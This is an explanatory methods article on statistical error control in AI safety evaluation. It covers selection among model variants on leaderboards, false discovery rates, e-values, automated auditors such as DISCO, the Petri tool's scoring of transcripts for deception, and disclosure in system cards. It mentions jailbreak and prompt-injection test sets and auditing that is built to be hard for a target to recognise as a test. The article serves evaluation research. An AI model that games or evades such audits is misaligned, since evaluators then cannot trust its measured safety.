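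When p-values are positively correlated in a way that keeps the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure valid, the filtered list's false discovery rate (FDR) stays within q if lowering p-values or adding discoveries never shortens that list. A filter that keeps one entry per hazard meets this condition. The unfiltered list's FDR also stays within q under the same conditions, so a report can print both lists.

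### Choosing among model versions

Developers usually test several versions of a model before releasing one. Suppose 27 versions are all exactly at the unacceptable limit for a hazard, and the developer releases whichever one passes a safety test at the 0.05 level. If the results are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one version will pass. Controlling the FDR across the hazards tested on that version doesn't correct for this, because the calculation leaves out the other 26 versions.

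The figure of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard measures preference rather than safety, but it is the best-documented case of this kind of selection. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. The leaderboard let developers withhold the scores of variants they didn't release.

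The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if the models are identical. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two copies of the same model to a leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions that differed scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Many of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard and therefore a stake in the outcome.

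*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect and points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. LMArena is right that the gap between the copies is ordinary noise. The intervals extend about 21 points to each side, so two copies would differ by 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. But a developer who can publish the better of two scores benefits from this noise. With intervals of that width, the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 22 points too high on average.

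LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible because more votes make each score less noisy. The simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are weaker evidence. The paper reports about 100 points with 10 variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 in another, and LMArena objects that these gains depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ.

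The private testing is documented, but Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they couldn't show that Meta published its highest-scoring variant. Google models reached first place on November 14 and again on November 21, 2024, which they also take as a sign of parallel testing. That suspicion is reasonable, but two releases in quick succession could produce the same pattern.

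LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Some of a winner's lead may be real, but if real differences and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, about half of the lead will disappear on fresh data. LMArena's remedy relies on fresh votes to correct for this. It first planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The policy LMArena (2025) published in September applies a "preliminary" label to any model with votes from before its release, however many variants the developer tested.

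*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the current policy of the renamed organisation, Arena, still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its score settles. They can't stop the test of a model that is already public. Singh and colleagues had asked the organisation to go further by publishing every score and capping the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. New votes eventually correct the released model's score, but readers still don't learn how many variants the developer tried.

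The version tested may also differ from the version released. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick model on the leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers who want a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Similarly, a safety test of one version doesn't establish anything about another.

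For a safety test, retesting the chosen version on fresh prompts also takes fewer prompts than correcting for all the versions. If the limit on unsafe answers is 2%, a version needs 149 prompts without an unsafe answer to pass at the 0.05 significance level. Bonferroni's correction for 27 versions raises this to 312 prompts each, or 8,424 in total. Screening all 27 with 149 prompts each and retesting one on another 149 takes 4,172.

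### Prompts, graders and attempts

An evaluator can select among ways of running a test as well as among models. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) report that organisations use different judges, reporting conventions and numbers of attempts when they test for safety. There may be good reasons for these differences, so they aren't evidence of selection. But if a developer hasn't fixed these details in advance, the results can influence which ones it chooses.

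The number of attempts can determine whether a model passes a test. Suppose a jailbreak prompt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent. The attacker succeeds at least once in 1% of cases with one attempt, 3% with three and 63% with 100. If the limit is 2%, the model passes with one attempt and fails with three. A developer who tries both and reports only the pass is reporting an accurate result, but has determined the conclusion by choosing which result to report.

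The choice of judge for one test can also affect which other tests count as discoveries. If a more lenient judge had marked 4 of the 100 answers in test 2 as unsafe instead of 7, its p-value would have been 0.14 instead of 0.004. BH would then have yielded one discovery instead of four, as in the earlier example of repeated runs.

Many reports don't provide p-values. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the others, selectively running or reporting tests would inflate the scores, and readers would have no error rate to correct.

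### When leaving out tests is harmless

BH needs no adjustment for excluded tests if the rule for excluding them is unrelated to the p-values of true nulls, because the remaining null p-values then have the same distribution as before. So Benjamini and Bogomolov require no correction for families selected without looking at the results. Leaving out irrelevant tests in advance can also reveal more flaws, because it reduces m, the number of tests.

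If the evaluator removes tests 9 and 10 beforehand because every model of the past year has passed them, BH on the remaining eight gives five discoveries with a valid 5% limit. Removing them after seeing their p-values of 0.55 and 0.83 gives the same five discoveries but no guarantee. The guarantee depends on when and why the evaluator removed the tests, which the reported numbers don't show.

An evaluator may also remove a test after running it, if the reason doesn't depend on how the model scored. For example, Gringras removed sycophancy answers from his scaffolding study because they came from the wrong model. Other rules can seem unrelated to the score but still depend on it. An evaluator might drop any test in which more than 10% of the answers failed to arrive. This is harmless if the network caused the failures, but if a filter blocked the unsafe answers and returned an error instead,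 the rule removes the tests on which the model did worst.

Searching for broken tests can be selective even if every fault found is real. Many tests contain some ambiguous prompts or grading mistakes. If a developer examines only the five tests with p-values below 0.05 and finds a fault in test 2, removing that test leaves one discovery instead of four. The developer would miss any faults in the other five tests, including faults that hid a flaw in the model. To avoid this, the developer can have someone who hasn't seen the results check all ten tests against the same criteria.

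## What happens when an automated auditor invents the tests as it goes?

The corrections for selective inclusion all start from a list of tests that someone ran or could have run. With an automated auditor, there may be no such list. The auditor is a language model that proposes a hypothesis about another model (the target), prompts it, reads the answers and decides what to try next. The target's answers therefore determine which hypotheses the auditor tests and how many.

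Suppose an auditor sends 100 prompts on each of 50 topics to a target whose rate of unsafe answers is exactly at the 2% limit on every topic. There is a 54% chance that at least one topic will have six or more unsafe answers. The auditor might then propose that the target is unsafe on that topic. Testing this hypothesis on the same 100 answers gives a p-value below 0.02, although the target has no flaw. With 100 fresh prompts on that topic, the chance of such a low p-value is only 1.5%.

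If the 50 topics were fixed in advance, the evaluator could run BH on all 50. But a language model can group the same answers in many other ways. Ten yes/no features of a prompt, such as whether it is in French or mentions a deadline, define 200 groups of prompts that share one or two features. An auditor that describes whatever the unsafe answers have in common has in effect searched all these groups, plus any others it would have reported if the answers had been different. Nobody can count all of those groups, so the evaluator doesn't know what value of m to use in BH.

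Fresh data makes a single test valid, but it doesn't correct for the number of tests or make it valid to keep retesting a promising hypothesis. If the auditor tests a true null on five fresh batches and reports the lowest p-value, it will be at or below 0.05 about 23% of the time.

### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, with an expected value of at most 1 when the null is true. We can think of it as the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null. If the null is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ending with $20 or more is at most 1 in 20.

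Suppose the null hypothesis is that the target gives unsafe answers at least 2% of the time. The evaluator can multiply the balance by 1/0.98 after each safe answer and set it to zero after an unsafe one. If the true rate is exactly 2%, the expected multiplier is 0.98 × 1/0.98 = 1, and at higher rates it is less than 1. The balance passes 20 after 149 safe answers in a row, which is also the number of prompts the ordinary test needs at the 0.05 level. But with the e-value, the evaluator can check the balance after every answer and choose whether to continue. With a more cautious bet, the balance would grow more slowly but would not fall to zero after an unsafe answer.

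An evaluator can also multiply e-values from successive batches. The product is itself an e-value if each new one has an expected value of at most 1 given everything that came before. Statisticians call this running product an e-process. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the evaluator continues. Multiplying p-values gives no such guarantee. Two p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but two independent tests of a true null give a product that low about 17% of the time.

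A formula called a calibrator converts a p-value into an e-value. Madras and colleagues use

E = κ·p^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, this is E = 0.5·p^(−0.5), which averages exactly 1 if the p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Test 2 in the running example has a p-value of 0.004 and so an e-value of 7.9. If a second batch of 100 fresh prompts gave the same result, the product would be 62.5. A batch with a p-value above 0.25 has an e-value below 1 and reduces the product.

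### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted BH to this kind of evidence. Their procedure, e-BH, sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest, so that E[k] is the k-th largest. It then finds the largest k for which

k·E[k] / K ≥ 1/α

and rejects the null hypotheses with the k largest e-values. This is the same as running BH on the values 1/E.

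The next table shows the evidence needed to reject hypotheses in a set of ten at α = 0.1. The p-values for e-BH assume one batch per hypothesis and the calibrator E = 0.5·p^(−0.5). Boosted e-BH, also from Wang and Ramdas, first multiplies each e-value by a factor calculated from its distribution under the null. Here that factor is about 4.8.

| Number of discoveries | E-value each needs | P-value each needs: e-BH | Boosted e-BH | BH |
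|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.000025 | 0.0006 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.0023 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.0006 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.059 | 0.10 |

In the ten-test suite at level 0.1, e-BH makes no discoveries, with or without boosting, while BH makes five and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction makes two. Most of this loss comes from the calibrator. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), every procedure that controls the FDR is e-BH with some choice of e-values. For example, Wang gives a different calibrator that turns e-BH into the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. But *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that in practice e-BH often has an FDR far below its target, so it misses real effects it could have reported.

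In return, e-BH controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values. Wang's proof is short. Let R be the number of discoveries.

1. If e-BH rejects a null hypothesis, its e-value E is at least K/(α·R).
2. Each false discovery adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, and by step 1 this is at most α·E/K.
3. The false discovery proportion is therefore at most the sum of α·E/K over all true nulls.
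4. Each true null's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α times the share of nulls that are true.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are correlated, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence. This is useful when an auditor's hypotheses overlap, as with "the target helps with fraud" and "the target helps write phishing emails".

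The proof does require K to be fixed in advance. Suppose every null hypothesis is true and the auditor tests up to ten of them, one at a time. The i-th hypothesis gets an e-value of 10·i if its p-value is at most 0.1/i and zero otherwise, so its expected value is 1. The auditor stops at the first non-zero e-value. If the evaluator sets K to the number of hypotheses tested so far, that e-value is always just large enough for a discovery at α = 0.1, and the FDR is 26%, compared with less than 1% when K is fixed at ten.

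### Testing an auditor's proposals on fresh data

Madras and colleagues first used e-BH as a wrapper around existing auditors. The auditor spends half the queries exploring, then submits a list of hypotheses, up to a maximum number set beforehand. The evaluator divides the other half among these hypotheses, computes a p-value for each from the new answers only, converts the p-values to e-values and applies boosted e-BH. With 900 queries and ten hypotheses, each hypothesis gets 45 new queries.

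Ordinary BH would often work here too. The family of hypotheses is fixed once the auditor submits its list. If each hypothesis then gets its own fresh queries and the target doesn't change or remember earlier conversations, the p-values are independent. With ten hypotheses, BH would allow five discoveries if their p-values were at most 0.05, while boosted e-BH would require p-values of at most 0.015. The wrapper may therefore miss more discoveries than necessary. E-BH becomes more useful when several hypotheses share the same answers, or when the auditor keeps choosing what to test as results come in.

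### DISCO

The wrapper can't return to exploring after the first half. DISCO, the second method in the paper, combines exploring and testing.

1. The auditor proposes a new hypothesis or chooses an earlier one.
2. It sends a batch of fresh queries about that hypothesis to the target.
3. A statistical test on the answers gives a p-value.
4. DISCO converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running product.
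5. The hypothesis is closed to further queries once its product reaches a ceiling or it has had a maximum number of batches.
6. When the queries run out, DISCO applies e-BH with K set to the number of hypotheses actually tested.

Step 6 is meant to recover lost discoveries. An ordinary e-BH analysis would need an upper bound on K before the search begins. In one experiment, the auditor has 900 queries in batches of 30, so it could test up to 30 hypotheses. If it uses two batches per hypothesis, it tests only 15. Setting K to 30 then has the same effect as adding 15 worthless tests, and it doubles the e-value each discovery needs. For a group of five discoveries at α = 0.1, the required e-value rises from 30 to 60. With one batch per hypothesis, doubling the e-value requires a p-value four times smaller.

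As the 26% example showed, counting the hypotheses afterwards can break the guarantee. DISCO prevents this with four assumptions:

- **Closed hypotheses:** the ceiling and the maximum number of batches are fixed in advance, and a closed hypothesis gets no more queries.
- **Coarse feedback:** when choosing what to test next, the auditor sees only which broad range each running product falls in, and never the target's answers.
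- **Known p-values:** the distribution of p-values under a true null is known, which the experiments achieve by adding a random element to exact tests.
- **No memory:** the target's answer depends only on the current prompt.

Coarse feedback does most of the work. A true null's exact e-value can influence how many hypotheses the auditor tests only through the ranges that the auditor sees. Once we know those ranges, the e-value and K are independent, and the proof can treat K as fixed. The remaining danger is that a true null reaches the ceiling. Madras and colleagues count every such case as a complete failure, which gives the bound

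FDR ≤ α·A + M·P

Here M is the largest possible number of hypotheses, P is the chance that a true null reaches the ceiling, and A is the highest average e-value of a true null that stays below the ceiling.

The bound depends heavily on the settings. With α = 0.05, at most 30 hypotheses, three batches each, κ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 200, the bound is 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50, it is 12%, although a more careful calculation lowers that to 6.8%. If the auditor sees three ranges instead of two, with κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 200, the bound is 28%. An evaluator can keep the bound low by running e-BH at a stricter level.

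Without the assumption of known p-values, the paper's general bound is α + M/C, where M is the number of hypotheses and C is the ceiling. For 30 hypotheses and a ceiling of 50, the second term is 60%. Reducing it to 5% would require a ceiling of 600.

### What the experiments found

Madras and colleagues compared these methods on five tasks, testing GPT-4o mini and models from Google's Gemini family. Two tasks involved text. One was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and the other was to find topics on which it answers without hedging words such as "perhaps". The remaining three involved images. They were to find prompts that produce images of cats of a particular colour, prompts that produce images of right-handed people, and patterns that a model can complete symmetrically.

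Five auditors came from earlier research. The self-report auditor asks the target to describe its own behaviour. Uniform probing spreads queries evenly over fixed categories, and repeated-sample probing asks fewer questions several times each. Adaptive red teaming chooses each batch of difficult prompts after seeing the results of the previous one, while the investigator agent also keeps a log of everything it has tried. None of them runs a statistical test before reporting a behaviour.

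Two other methods search in rounds, as DISCO does. The fixed-bound method applies e-BH with the largest possible K. The simple-threshold method reports any hypothesis whose running product reaches 1/α, regardless of how many hypotheses there are. Every method had the same number of queries, and all the corrected ones were set to α = 0.1. The table shows estimated FDRs and the average number of true discoveries per run.

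| Method | FDR, text | True discoveries, text | FDR, images | True discoveries, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 1.0 | 67% | 3.6 |
| Uniform probing | 70% | 1.3 | 67% | 2.0 |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 2.2 | 59% | 2.6 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 3.1 | 51% | 3.7 |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 4.0 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Self-report + e-BH | 1% | 0.5 | 19% | 2.4 |
| Investigator agent + e-BH | 2% | 3.0 | 10% | 2.4 |
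| Fixed bound | 1% | 4.4 | under 1% | 4.1 |
| Simple threshold | 1% | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 |
| DISCO | under 1% | 7.1 | 1% | 6.9 |

As reported earlier, the FDR averaged over all tasks was about 0.4 to 0.95 without correction and around 0.1 with the wrapper, but using the wrapper lost 36% of the true discoveries. DISCO found more than twice as many true behaviours as the wrapped investigator agent and over 60% more than the fixed-bound method. On the symmetry task, however, DISCO found 1.05 true behaviours per run, slightly fewer than the wrapped investigator agent's 1.25.

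An auditor's reliability also depended on the model running it. On the recipe task, the target was always Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 83% when Gemini 3.5 Flash was also the auditor, 75% with GPT-4o and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking was different for repeated-sample probing, which had an FDR of 82% with Gemini, 20% with GPT-4o and 52% with Claude. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an auditing method will be as reliable after they change the model that runs it.

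A hypothesis can sound plausible without any data and turn out to be a false discovery. Based on a self-report from the image model GPT Image 2, the auditor claimed that the model completed fewer than 90% of complex patterns correctly. In 100 fresh attempts, the model completed 99 correctly. The investigator agent made a similar claim about half-hidden Chinese characters, and the model completed 95 out of 100.

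The simple threshold found slightly more true behaviours than DISCO on text and had an estimated FDR of 1%, even though it doesn't guarantee a limit on the FDR. It probably did well because real behaviours were easy to find in these tasks. Madras and colleagues also ran simulations in which real behaviours were sparse and the truth was known. The simple threshold exceeded its FDR target in these simulations, while DISCO and the fixed-bound method stayed within theirs at all four levels from 0.01 to 0.2. An evaluator who doesn't know how common flaws are can't rely on the simple threshold.

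Hiding the answers from the auditor didn't seem to hurt the search. In half of DISCO's results, the auditor sees the exact e-values and details of the answers, and the final analysis is stricter to compensate. This version made 5.3 true discoveries per run on text, compared with 8.9 for the version with coarse feedback. On images, the two were nearly equal, at 6.8 and 7.0. These figures reflect both the quality of the search and the strictness of the analysis, so they don't show that seeing less helps an auditor choose better hypotheses.

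### Limits of the evidence

The tasks were all benign, and the behaviours were often common enough to show up in a few dozen answers, but safety failures can be much rarer. In its experiments, DISCO dropped any hypothesis whose running product fell below 0.99. Suppose a target gives unsafe answers to 5% of prompts, the limit is 2%, and the auditor uses batches of 30 with κ = 0.5. DISCO would drop this real flaw after the first batch about 42% of the time. Larger batches would help, but the auditor could explore fewer hypotheses with the same number of queries.

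Nobody had a list of the targets' real behaviours, so Madras and colleagues estimated the truth by replication. They tested each discovery on 100 new queries and counted it as true if the p-value was at most 0.05. In the earlier example, a test of a 2% limit with 100 queries missed a true rate of 5% in 62% of repetitions, so a similar check would label many real safety flaws as false. They mainly estimated the FDR by doubling the share of replication p-values above 0.5, which can give a different result from counting the discoveries that failed to replicate. On the hedging task, this estimate was 100% for repeated-sample probing, although about one in seven of that method's discoveries replicated.

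The model that proposed a hypothesis also wrote the replication queries and built the automatic graders that judged the answers. If it misunderstood or misgraded the behaviour the first time, it could do so again. Replication of this kind mainly catches chance findings, so the estimated FDR of 1% doesn't include errors that repeat.

Some auditors wrapped with e-BH also exceeded the target FDR. On the handedness task, self-report with e-BH had an estimated FDR of 29% (interval 19% to 42%), and adaptive red teaming with e-BH had 21%. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses were too vague to test properly. That would explain the excess, because e-BH isn't guaranteed to control the FDR when the p-values behind the e-values are invalid. In the methods that search in rounds, the auditor had to choose the statistical test and the null hypothesis before generating any queries, and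 it couldn't change them later.

DISCO's guarantee in these experiments was slightly weaker than a 10% limit because it used a bound calculated after each run, which holds only if no true null reaches the ceiling. The chance that one does was at most 4.1% on average for text and 2.3% for images. Adding this chance raises the overall limits to about 14% and 12%, still far above the estimated rates.

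A discovery may also depend on how the auditor writes its prompts. If an auditor finds that a model gives dangerous advice to users who mention a deadline, the result applies to prompts from that auditor's generator, but real users may mention deadlines in other ways. More queries from the same generator can't show whether the result holds for prompts written differently, and Madras and colleagues leave that question to future work.

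### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a widely used open-source auditing tool and first applied it to 14 models with 111 starting instructions. An auditor model simulates a situation for the target model, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations harder for a target to recognise as tests. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

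Anthropic's summaries of Petri don't mention false discovery rates or any other error control. Gautam and colleagues, who tested Petri 2.0 independently, describe it as a tool for finding behaviours for experts to review. It scores each transcript on 38 dimensions by default, and users decide which to use and how to combine them. Gautam and colleagues argue that such transcripts and scores don't by themselves give a repeatable result that accounts for uncertainty. They also found that about a third of the dimensions carried most of the information for comparing models.

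Petri has several opportunities to select its results. Anthropic explains that the auditor adjusts to what the target does and can roll back a conversation, and that the tool picks out the most interesting transcripts. If a target misbehaves in 2% of attempts and the auditor tries 20 times, it has a 33% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, so a single transcript gives little idea of how common the behaviour is.

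An evaluator can still use Petri for a valid comparison with a fixed family of tests by setting the starting instructions, dimensions and number of runs beforehand. The auditor can then adapt freely within each conversation, because its behaviour is part of the measuring instrument. Comparing a new model with the previous one on all 38 dimensions takes 38 tests. Without correction, about two of them would show a difference at the 0.05 level even if the models behaved identically. Correction is harder when someone notices a new pattern in the transcripts and wants to report it. That pattern needs its own test on fresh conversations.

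Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, is closer to a conventional test. Madras and colleagues mention it only briefly, among methods that measure a behaviour over a set of generated prompts, and don't say whether it corrects for multiple testing. If an evaluator chooses the behaviours before generating the prompts, the evaluator can apply BH to all of them as one family. If the evaluator keeps revising the description of a behaviour until the target shows it, every version counts as a hypothesis, and the final one needs testing on fresh prompts.

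## What must a report disclose for readers to check its findings?

Anyone can rerun BH on a published list of p-values in a few minutes, but the result depends on whether the list is complete. Five p-values below 0.05 could come from the only five tests the evaluator ran or be the lowest five of a hundred. To tell which, a reader needs information about tests that aren't on the list, and many published evaluations don't report even basic statistics.

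### Present practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They started with 46,114 articles from six major conferences, narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword and then to 522 with the help of GPT-4o mini, and gave those to 29 expert reviewers. Only 16% of the final 445 used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test to compare results.

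The share that corrected for multiple testing can't be higher than 16% and is probably much lower, because a single confidence interval was enough to count. The 16% is itself approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles had an average agreement of 0.52 across all questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the figure may not hold for safety tests or for the reports that developers publish with new models.

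Two other results from the review affect how far readers can trust p-values. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any questions drawn at random from a defined set of tasks. A p-value from hand-picked prompts is weak evidence of how the model behaves on other prompts of the same kind. And 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, so a suite that combines several benchmarks may count the same questions twice. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to document any reuse and to compare results with the original.

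Developers report their own tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. In some respects, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses more than most of those articles. It gives 95% intervals for Astra's refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and names two prompt-injection tests that OpenAI retired because recent models had saturated them. For attacks that adapt over several turns, it shows how the success rate changes with the number of attempts, so OpenAI can't report only the most favorable rate.

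Other claims are harder to check. On harmful requests that include images, OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a decline in the hate category "is not statistically significant". The text doesn't give the p-value, the number of comparisons or how large a decline the test could have detected. OpenAI also writes that Astra was on par with or better than Sol in all safety evaluations. Claiming that two models are "on par" requires a margin for how much their results can differ, but that passage doesn't state one.

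Astra also scored higher than Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18. If the two models were equally safe and the categories were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 64. That is fair evidence that Astra is better in at least one category, but showing that it is better in all six would require a separate statistical test for each.

Readers need the counts behind a percentage to judge how precise it is. According to OpenAI, resistance to one kind of prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The remaining 0.21% failure rate could mean 2 failures in 950 attacks (95% interval 0.03% to 0.76%) or 21 in 10,000 (0.13% to 0.32%).

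The choice of prompts can also favour the newer model. OpenAI generated its fixed jailbreak prompts with attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of attack prompts, and their failures are independent. If a test set contained only prompts that defeated the older model, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI explains the design and says it expected earlier models to score lower. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. These prompts help show whether Astra's robustness extends beyond the attacks it was trained on, but they don't make the comparison with older models fair.

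Developers also correct their cards after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, after finding a misconfiguration. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected a score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and noted that it had re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had described a grading change that it hadn't yet made when it ran the tests. These logs are most useful when they give both the old and the new score, because readers can then see whether the corrections tend to favour the developer.

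### Six disclosures

The table lists what a report should disclose, the distortion that each item exposes, and an example from the ten-test suite.

| Disclosure | Distortion it exposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The family and the direction of the nulls, fixed before the results | Redrawing families to get a preferred list, or presenting an inconclusive test as proof of safety | Two families of five can give three, four or five discoveries |
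| Every test run, including dropped ones, with reasons | Selective inclusion | Without tests 1 and 2, there are no discoveries |
| All p-values or raw counts | A missing or incorrect correction | The same results give five discoveries without correction, four with BH and two with Holm |
| Discoveries and expected false share for each class | A reliable class that hides an unreliable one | The share is 3% for neglected behaviours and 9.5% for refusals |
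| Tests added since the last version | Padding, and apparent trends between versions | Adding ten easy tests leaves two discoveries |
| Results without each class and without near-certain tests | Discoveries that depend on unrelated tests | Without tests 9 and 10, there are five discoveries |

Raw counts are more useful than p-values because readers can use them to apply a different limit or check the original calculation. But the counts depend on how the evaluator scored the answers. In his scaffolding study, Gringras checked 407 of a scaffold's intermediate answers for leaked information. A keyword search flagged 160 of them (39.3%), but a judge model flagged only 18 (4.4%). A report therefore needs to state the scoring rule next to the counts.

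Evaluators can report whole tests dropped from a safety suite the way systematic reviews report excluded studies, by publishing how many were dropped and why. Ulurmak and Kurban report that they found 2,734 records for their survey, removed 527 duplicates, assessed 389 studies in detail and excluded 16 of those for recorded reasons, which left 373. Gringras gives a similar tally for his 2,696 excluded answers: 625 were empty, 5 couldn't be graded, 2,000 came from the wrong model and 66 had the wrong prompt.

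If a report omits a registered test, a reader can still work out how much the omission might matter. Suppose the evaluator registered all ten tests but reported only tests 3 to 10, with no discoveries. If the reader sets the two missing p-values to 1 and runs BH on all ten, there are still no discoveries. If the reader sets them to 0, both missing tests become discoveries, along with tests 3 and 4. The omission could therefore hide up to four discoveries. The reader can run this check only if they know that the family had ten tests.

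### A model report for the ten-test suite

A full report on the invented suite fits in a short table. Suppose test 2 is new in this version, every recent model has passed tests 9 and 10, and an eleventh test failed for technical reasons.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A list of behaviours on which one fixed version of the model exceeds the agreed limit |
| Family and method | Eleven tests registered before the first run, with BH at q = 0.05 |
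| Nulls | All flaw-finding: the model is within the limit |
| Dropped tests | One, because a server failure left no answers to score. Counting it as a test with no flaw would remove test 4 from the discoveries |
| P-values, tests 1 to 10 | 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.09, 0.21, 0.38, 0.55, 0.83 |
| Raw counts | Unsafe answers, prompts and limit for each test (for test 2: 7, 100 and 2%) |
| Discoveries | Tests 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
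| Expected false share | 4.75% overall, 3% for neglected behaviours (tests 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6), 9.5% for refusals (tests 4 and 7 to 10) |
| Added since the last version | Test 2. The nine older tests alone give one discovery, test 1 |
| Without neglected behaviours | No discoveries |
| Without refusals | Tests 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| Without near-certain tests (9 and 10) | Tests 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Demonstrations of safety | None. Tests 5 to 10 are inconclusive |

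The table shows that test 4 is the weakest of the four discoveries. It is no longer a discovery if the eleventh test is counted, if test 2 is left out, or if the refusal tests are analyzed alone, so an engineer should retest it on fresh prompts before spending much time on a fix. Test 1 remains a discovery in every version of the analysis that includes it.

The recomputed lists help readers interpret the registered list but don't replace it. An evaluator who added Test 5 to the discoveries because it appears in two of the recomputed lists would be choosing the family of tests after seeing the results.

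The row on added tests prevents a misleading comparison with the last report. If the previous model had one discovery on the nine older tests, the total would have risen from one to four, even though the new model also has only one discovery when those nine tests are analyzed alone. Tests 3 and 4 became discoveries only because test 2 was added to the family.

### Preregistration in practice

Preregistration means filing hypotheses and an analysis plan in a time-stamped archive before collecting the data. Gringras considers it almost non-existent in AI safety evaluation. He registered his scaffolding study on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, listing four main hypotheses, the 2-point equivalence margin and rules for excluding data.

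The February 2026 post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that three of five directional predictions failed. The failed predictions were that a scaffold with a critic would make models refuse more harmless requests, that truthfulness would stay the same in every scaffold, and that safety would fall steadily as scaffolds became more complex. The map-reduce scaffold lowered truthfulness by about 19 points. In the current paper, average safety is almost the same for direct prompting and the two simpler scaffolds (75.9%, 75.1% and 75.0%), then drops to 68.6% for map-reduce.

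The count of failed predictions has since changed. In the paper's current version, Gringras groups four directional predictions and treats the one about complexity separately. He confirms only one of the four, that the critic reduces sycophancy. The post reported that the critic reduced over-refusal, but the paper now reports a small, non-significant increase, from 30.9% to 32.0%. He had also predicted that scaffolds would make models choose "unknown" more often in a bias test. The critic had this effect but ReAct didn't, so he counts the prediction as unconfirmed.

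Registering a prediction doesn't completely settle what counts as success. If a prediction covers several scaffolds, the plan needs to state whether all of them must show the effect or only one. If the data change later, the report should give the verdict before and after the change.

Gringras also publishes a table of nine departures from the registered plan. He later corrected four of them to match the plan. The other five include a different main regression, a sixth model and a configuration error that limited scaffolded runs to 1,024 tokens, the same as direct runs, instead of the planned 2,048. His most serious mistake was in the plan itself, where the questions he registered as a sycophancy test measured factual knowledge about AI. He registered replacements in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control.

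For a second experiment, the researcher registered a plan to use fresh questions, but all 600 questions also appear in the main study, and he didn't run the registered tests. He therefore calls those results descriptive. Preregistration lets readers see these problems and adjust their confidence, although it didn't prevent any of them.

The study also shows why recomputing results without part of the data is worthwhile. The table gives Holm-corrected p-values for three scaffold comparisons.

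| Scaffold | Change in safety | P-value, all six models | P-value without Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 points | 0.017 | 0.16 |
| Critic | −0.8 points | 0.017 | 0.086 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 points | below 10⁻⁵⁶ | below 10⁻²⁵ |

Two of the three significant results depend on including one model, and that model was also the main tool Gringras used to build the testing software. The map-reduce result remains significant without that model, although the drop shrinks to 5.6 points. He also repeated the analysis with 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers. Map-reduce was significant in all 18 and ReAct in 12.

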